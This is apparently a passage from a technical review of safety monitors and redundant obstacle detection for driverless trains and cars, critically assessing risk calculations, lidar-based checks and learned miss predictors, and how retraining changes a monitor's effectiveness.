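*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the either-channel rule to a freight train with no staff on board. Its limit for reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

The basic unit is a module with two channels. One uses conventional image-processing software and the other a neural network, and each has its own camera, processor and power supply. A component called a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and signals an error if the channels disagree for long.

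The team's fault tree has two main routes to a missed obstacle. Either the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or both channels fail at once. The team turned the tree into a Markov model to calculate the probabilities, and found that sensor and voter faults hardly mattered. What remains is the product of the two channels' miss rates:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumed miss rate of one channel | 0.04 |
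| Both channels in a module miss | 0.04² = 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Assumed obstacles or degraded images per hour | 2/24 |
| Missed obstacles per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The limit is almost 300 times the last figure. The train needs all three modules to meet the limit, because one would miss 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour and two would miss 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still twice the limit. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not match its inputs.) The train brakes as soon as the three modules stop agreeing that the track is clear.

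The calculation multiplies six miss rates, so it holds only if all six channels miss independently. Suppose one obstacle in 100,000 is invisible to all of them, perhaps a grey concrete block at dusk. The train would then miss 8 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour, eight times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 can be invisible to all six channels. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take a test of about 2.5 million obstacles in which all six channels never miss the same one. At the assumed two obstacles a day, one train would need about 3,400 years to encounter that many.

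Gleirscher and colleagues propose an indirect test of independence instead. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. A chi-square test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test. The test's logic is also doubtful, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so it could find a relation even if their misses were independent. Channels that rely on different pixels could still both fail in poor light.

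Weather is the only shared cause of failure that the team accepts as unavoidable. The team expects at least one channel to detect when fog hides all shapes or snow turns the image into noise, and the train then makes an emergency stop. This check might miss thinner fog that hides a distant obstacle but leaves the nearby track visible.

A further test looks for types of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. It builds on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards:

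1. Engineers analyse the network mathematically to divide the images it recognises as obstacles into classes.
2. They draw random obstacle pictures from a large collection until every class has appeared.
3. They assume that an unrecognised type exists with a certain frequency, and calculate how many pictures they must draw to be nearly sure of seeing it as well.
4. If they draw that many and every picture fits a known class, they conclude that no such type exists.

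If a type makes up 1 in 1,000 obstacles, drawing about 3,000 independent pictures gives a 95% chance of including at least one obstacle of that type. The test cannot find a type that is missing from the collection. It also suits a much better network than the one in the calculation, because a network that misses 4% of obstacles would fail to recognise about 1 picture in 25.

The team acknowledges that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A network's misses are not random in that sense, so the team turns to ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. In a longer report from the same group, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider driverless freight and metro trains certifiable on this basis. They rule out high-speed passenger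 trains for now because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

### Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues designed Perception Simplex, a system with a second channel whose limits engineers can calculate. Apollo, the open-source software from earlier sections, drives the car, while a classical lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering runs beside it. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo's object list does not cover, and the car might not be able to stop before hitting it, the system overrides Apollo and brakes.

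A lidar's stacked lasers produce a column of points running outward along the road. On a flat road, the line from each point to the next is almost level. Where a point lies on an obstacle, the line turns steeply upward, and the algorithm treats a change of more than 10° as the start of an obstacle. The algorithm needs no training and does not have to recognise what the obstacle is.

From this rule, Bansal's team proved when the algorithm separates an upright obstacle from flat ground. Either at least two beams must hit the obstacle, or one beam must hit it high enough for the line from the last road point to rise by more than 10°. The team also extended the proof to sloping roads, raised obstacles and measurement noise. Three conditions must hold throughout:

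- Laser pulses return from the first solid surface they meet. Smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, this means 17 cm at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one point lies on the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof lidar first reaches the road 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need other sensors.

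The distance D at which the algorithm reliably detects an obstacle, less a small safety margin, sets the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration and L is the computing delay. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, such as the back of a saloon car, the safe speed with the team's simulated lidar is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed corresponds to a reliable detection distance of only about 21 m. The lidar has a range of 100 m, but at longer distances its beams are too far apart to guarantee enough hits on the obstacle. The team assumed a delay of 10 ms but measured up to 48 ms in the safety software. The longer delay lowers the safe speed by only about 1 km/h.

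Bad weather has a much larger effect. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The formula then gives about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

Bansal's team tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. After removing obstacles that were too close for the roof lidar or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 remained. The automatic comparison classed 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and counted no misses, because 153 had inaccurate labels and in ten the algorithm had detected one vehicle but split it into two boxes. This is encouraging, but each vehicle appears in many frames, so the test contains far fewer than 7,565 separate encounters. If the 16 scenes were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a miss in up to 17% of scenes.

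The team also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, using three set-ups: Apollo drove alone, the car braked immediately, or the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's object list and left the lidar algorithm to respond. At starting speeds below the 64 km/h limit, the car relying on the lidar algorithm did as well as the one that braked immediately. Above the limit, it had more collisions.

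It is less clear how much needless braking this would cause. In a run with a vehicle in the next lane, brief false detections made the car brake somewhat more than with Apollo alone, with little effect on its speed. That run began at walking pace, and the team did not measure how often false detections would stop a car in ordinary traffic. Even a justified override interrupts the journey until Apollo recovers. The proof also does not cover the steps that group points and filter out false detections, and such a filter could discard a real obstacle.

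Perception Simplex checks only whether an obstacle is among those the system has detected. In Tempe, Uber's system tracked the woman until impact but predicted her path wrongly, so this check would probably not have intervened. Perception Simplex's guarantee also would not have covered the three fatal Tesla crashes, which happened at 111 to 119 km/h.

### A smaller lidar monitor

In 2021, Buerkle and colleagues built a lighter monitor for the simple processors that carmakers can certify for safety. It divides a 100 by 100 m square around the car into cells and uses lidar points to estimate whether each cell contains an obstacle. If a cell is probably occupied and no reported object covers it, the monitor flags a miss. A separate check detects impossible movements, such as a sudden jump, but it needs earlier reports of the object, so it cannot catch an obstacle that the detector never reported.

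The team's 2021 tests covered position and speed errors but not missed objects, which earlier work had covered. The position results are still relevant because an object reported in the wrong place leaves the cells it actually occupies uncovered, as a missed object does. With 0.5 m cells, the lidar check caught over 90% of constant position errors of 0.7 m or more in a scene with pedestrians. On real lidar recordings, the detection rate levelled off at around 90% because other objects hid some of the targets. In simulation, the check raised no false alarms until the position noise reached about 0.3 m.

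The lidar check took 18 ms and the movement check 13 ms on the simpler of two test processors, fast enough to keep up with a detector. Unlike Bansal's team, Buerkle's team does not prove which missed obstacles the monitor will find, and it leaves the response to other software. Both systems also depend on laser pulses reflecting back to the sensor. If the main detector uses lidar too, both it and the check could miss a car that reflects almost no light toward the sensor.

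### Monitors that learn to predict misses

Another type of monitor uses the detector's internal signals or the driving conditions to estimate how likely a miss is, without looking for the obstacle itself.

TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues introduced earlier, summarises CenterPoint's internal signals over four successive frames. Its false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss in which it still raises an alarm. The test set contains 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, which is enough to work out what the rates mean in use:

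| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | False-alarm rate | Share of all frames with an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.76 | 79% | 18% |

At the 90% setting, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15%, the rate across all frames, to 20%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 5% of the frames without one contain a miss. With two test frames a second, the car would receive more than one alarm per second on average. It could not brake for each of them, and if it merely slowed down, it would be driving slowly most of the time. The alarm also does not identify the missed object, which may be a pedestrian just ahead or a parked car 50 m away. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore offer TRIM as a supplement to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism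 in its own right.

Results for camera detectors vary widely. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) combine signals from four layers of the detector in a monitor that learns how to weight them. When choosing between two frames in the same way, the monitor was right 72 to 91% of the time, depending on the detector and the images. At the chosen thresholds, it failed to flag 3 to 21% of frames with a miss. The 21% came from the combination of detector and images with the best score, 91%. On that combination, a simpler monitor scored 89% but failed to flag only 6%. A developer who chose by overall score would therefore have picked the monitor that overlooked more misses at its threshold.

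Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, present a monitor that compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a separate general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image when the two diverge. They tested it on everyday photographs containing people, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 84.5% of people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

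The share of people found rose because the monitor rejected images in which the detector had missed people, not because the detector found more of them. A moving car cannot skip the scenes its monitor rejects and can only respond to them cautiously. Even in the accepted images, the detector missed about one person in six. On unfamiliar material, such as cartoons and sketches, it found on average only 34% of the people in accepted images. For photographs in rain, snow or fog, the most relevant of these groups for driving, it found 71%.

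Salvi and colleagues gave up some accuracy to build a monitor whose rules people can read. It predicts whether the detector will miss something by applying "fuzzy" rules to the groups of driving conditions described earlier, which means an image can belong partly to a group. Engineers can use the same rules to specify where the detector should not operate, such as on certain badly lit city streets at night.

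At run time, the fuzzy monitor flagged only 4% of the test images that contained a miss, which made up about 41% of the test set. It caught none of the roughly ten misses that Salvi's team classed as hazardous. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught about half of all misses, but it also flagged around half of the images without one. The fuzzy monitor disturbed the driving far less, with false alarms in 1.4% of images. Salvi's team attributes the small safety gain to having already excluded the worst conditions. This does not explain much, since two images in five still contained a miss. The monitor's rules can identify a dark street but not whether someone is standing in it.

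### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows that a monitor's effectiveness can change when the driving software changes, so developers can't rely on testing the monitor only once. For example, if it prevents 75% of the crashes that one version would cause, they can't assume that multiplying a new version's crash rate by 0.25 will give the crash rate with the monitor.

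The researchers trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips. A separate monitor, which did not use machine learning, detected obstacles with lidar and triggered emergency braking. They then replayed the recorded trips with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

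| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, training made the network itself safer but made the car with the monitor crash more often. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, training reduced crashes by 26% for the network alone and increased them by 18% for the car with the monitor. Assuming that the monitor was still as effective as before would have led to underestimating the average crash rate by 39%.

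In an invented example, the network causes 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor stops 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it stops 20%. That leaves 8 + 16 = 24 crashes. If training removes 60 of the easy hazards, 18 crashes remain. The car is safer, even though the monitor now prevents only 55% of crashes instead of 76%. If training also introduces ten new hard hazards, there are 26 crashes, two more than at the start, although the total number of hazards has halved. A fall in the monitor's success rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the car is less safe. The car becomes less safe only if the new version causes more of the hazards that the monitor cannot handle.

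Terrosi's team presents the experiment as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor. The replay method also prevented the monitor's false alarms from causing crashes. The fifth version with its monitor still crashed less often than the first, so training had helped overall.

The same problem can arise with two detection channels. Suppose channel A misses 1 obstacle in 100 and channel B also misses a tenth of these, so that both miss 1 in 1,000. Retraining halves A's misses, but only by fixing obstacles that B was already catching. The obstacles that both miss are still 1 in 1,000, and B now misses a fifth of the obstacles that A misses. A developer who assumed that B still missed only a tenth of them would expect 1 in 2,000. To avoid such mistakes, Terrosi and colleagues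 want developers to test the complete system after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than testing the parts separately.
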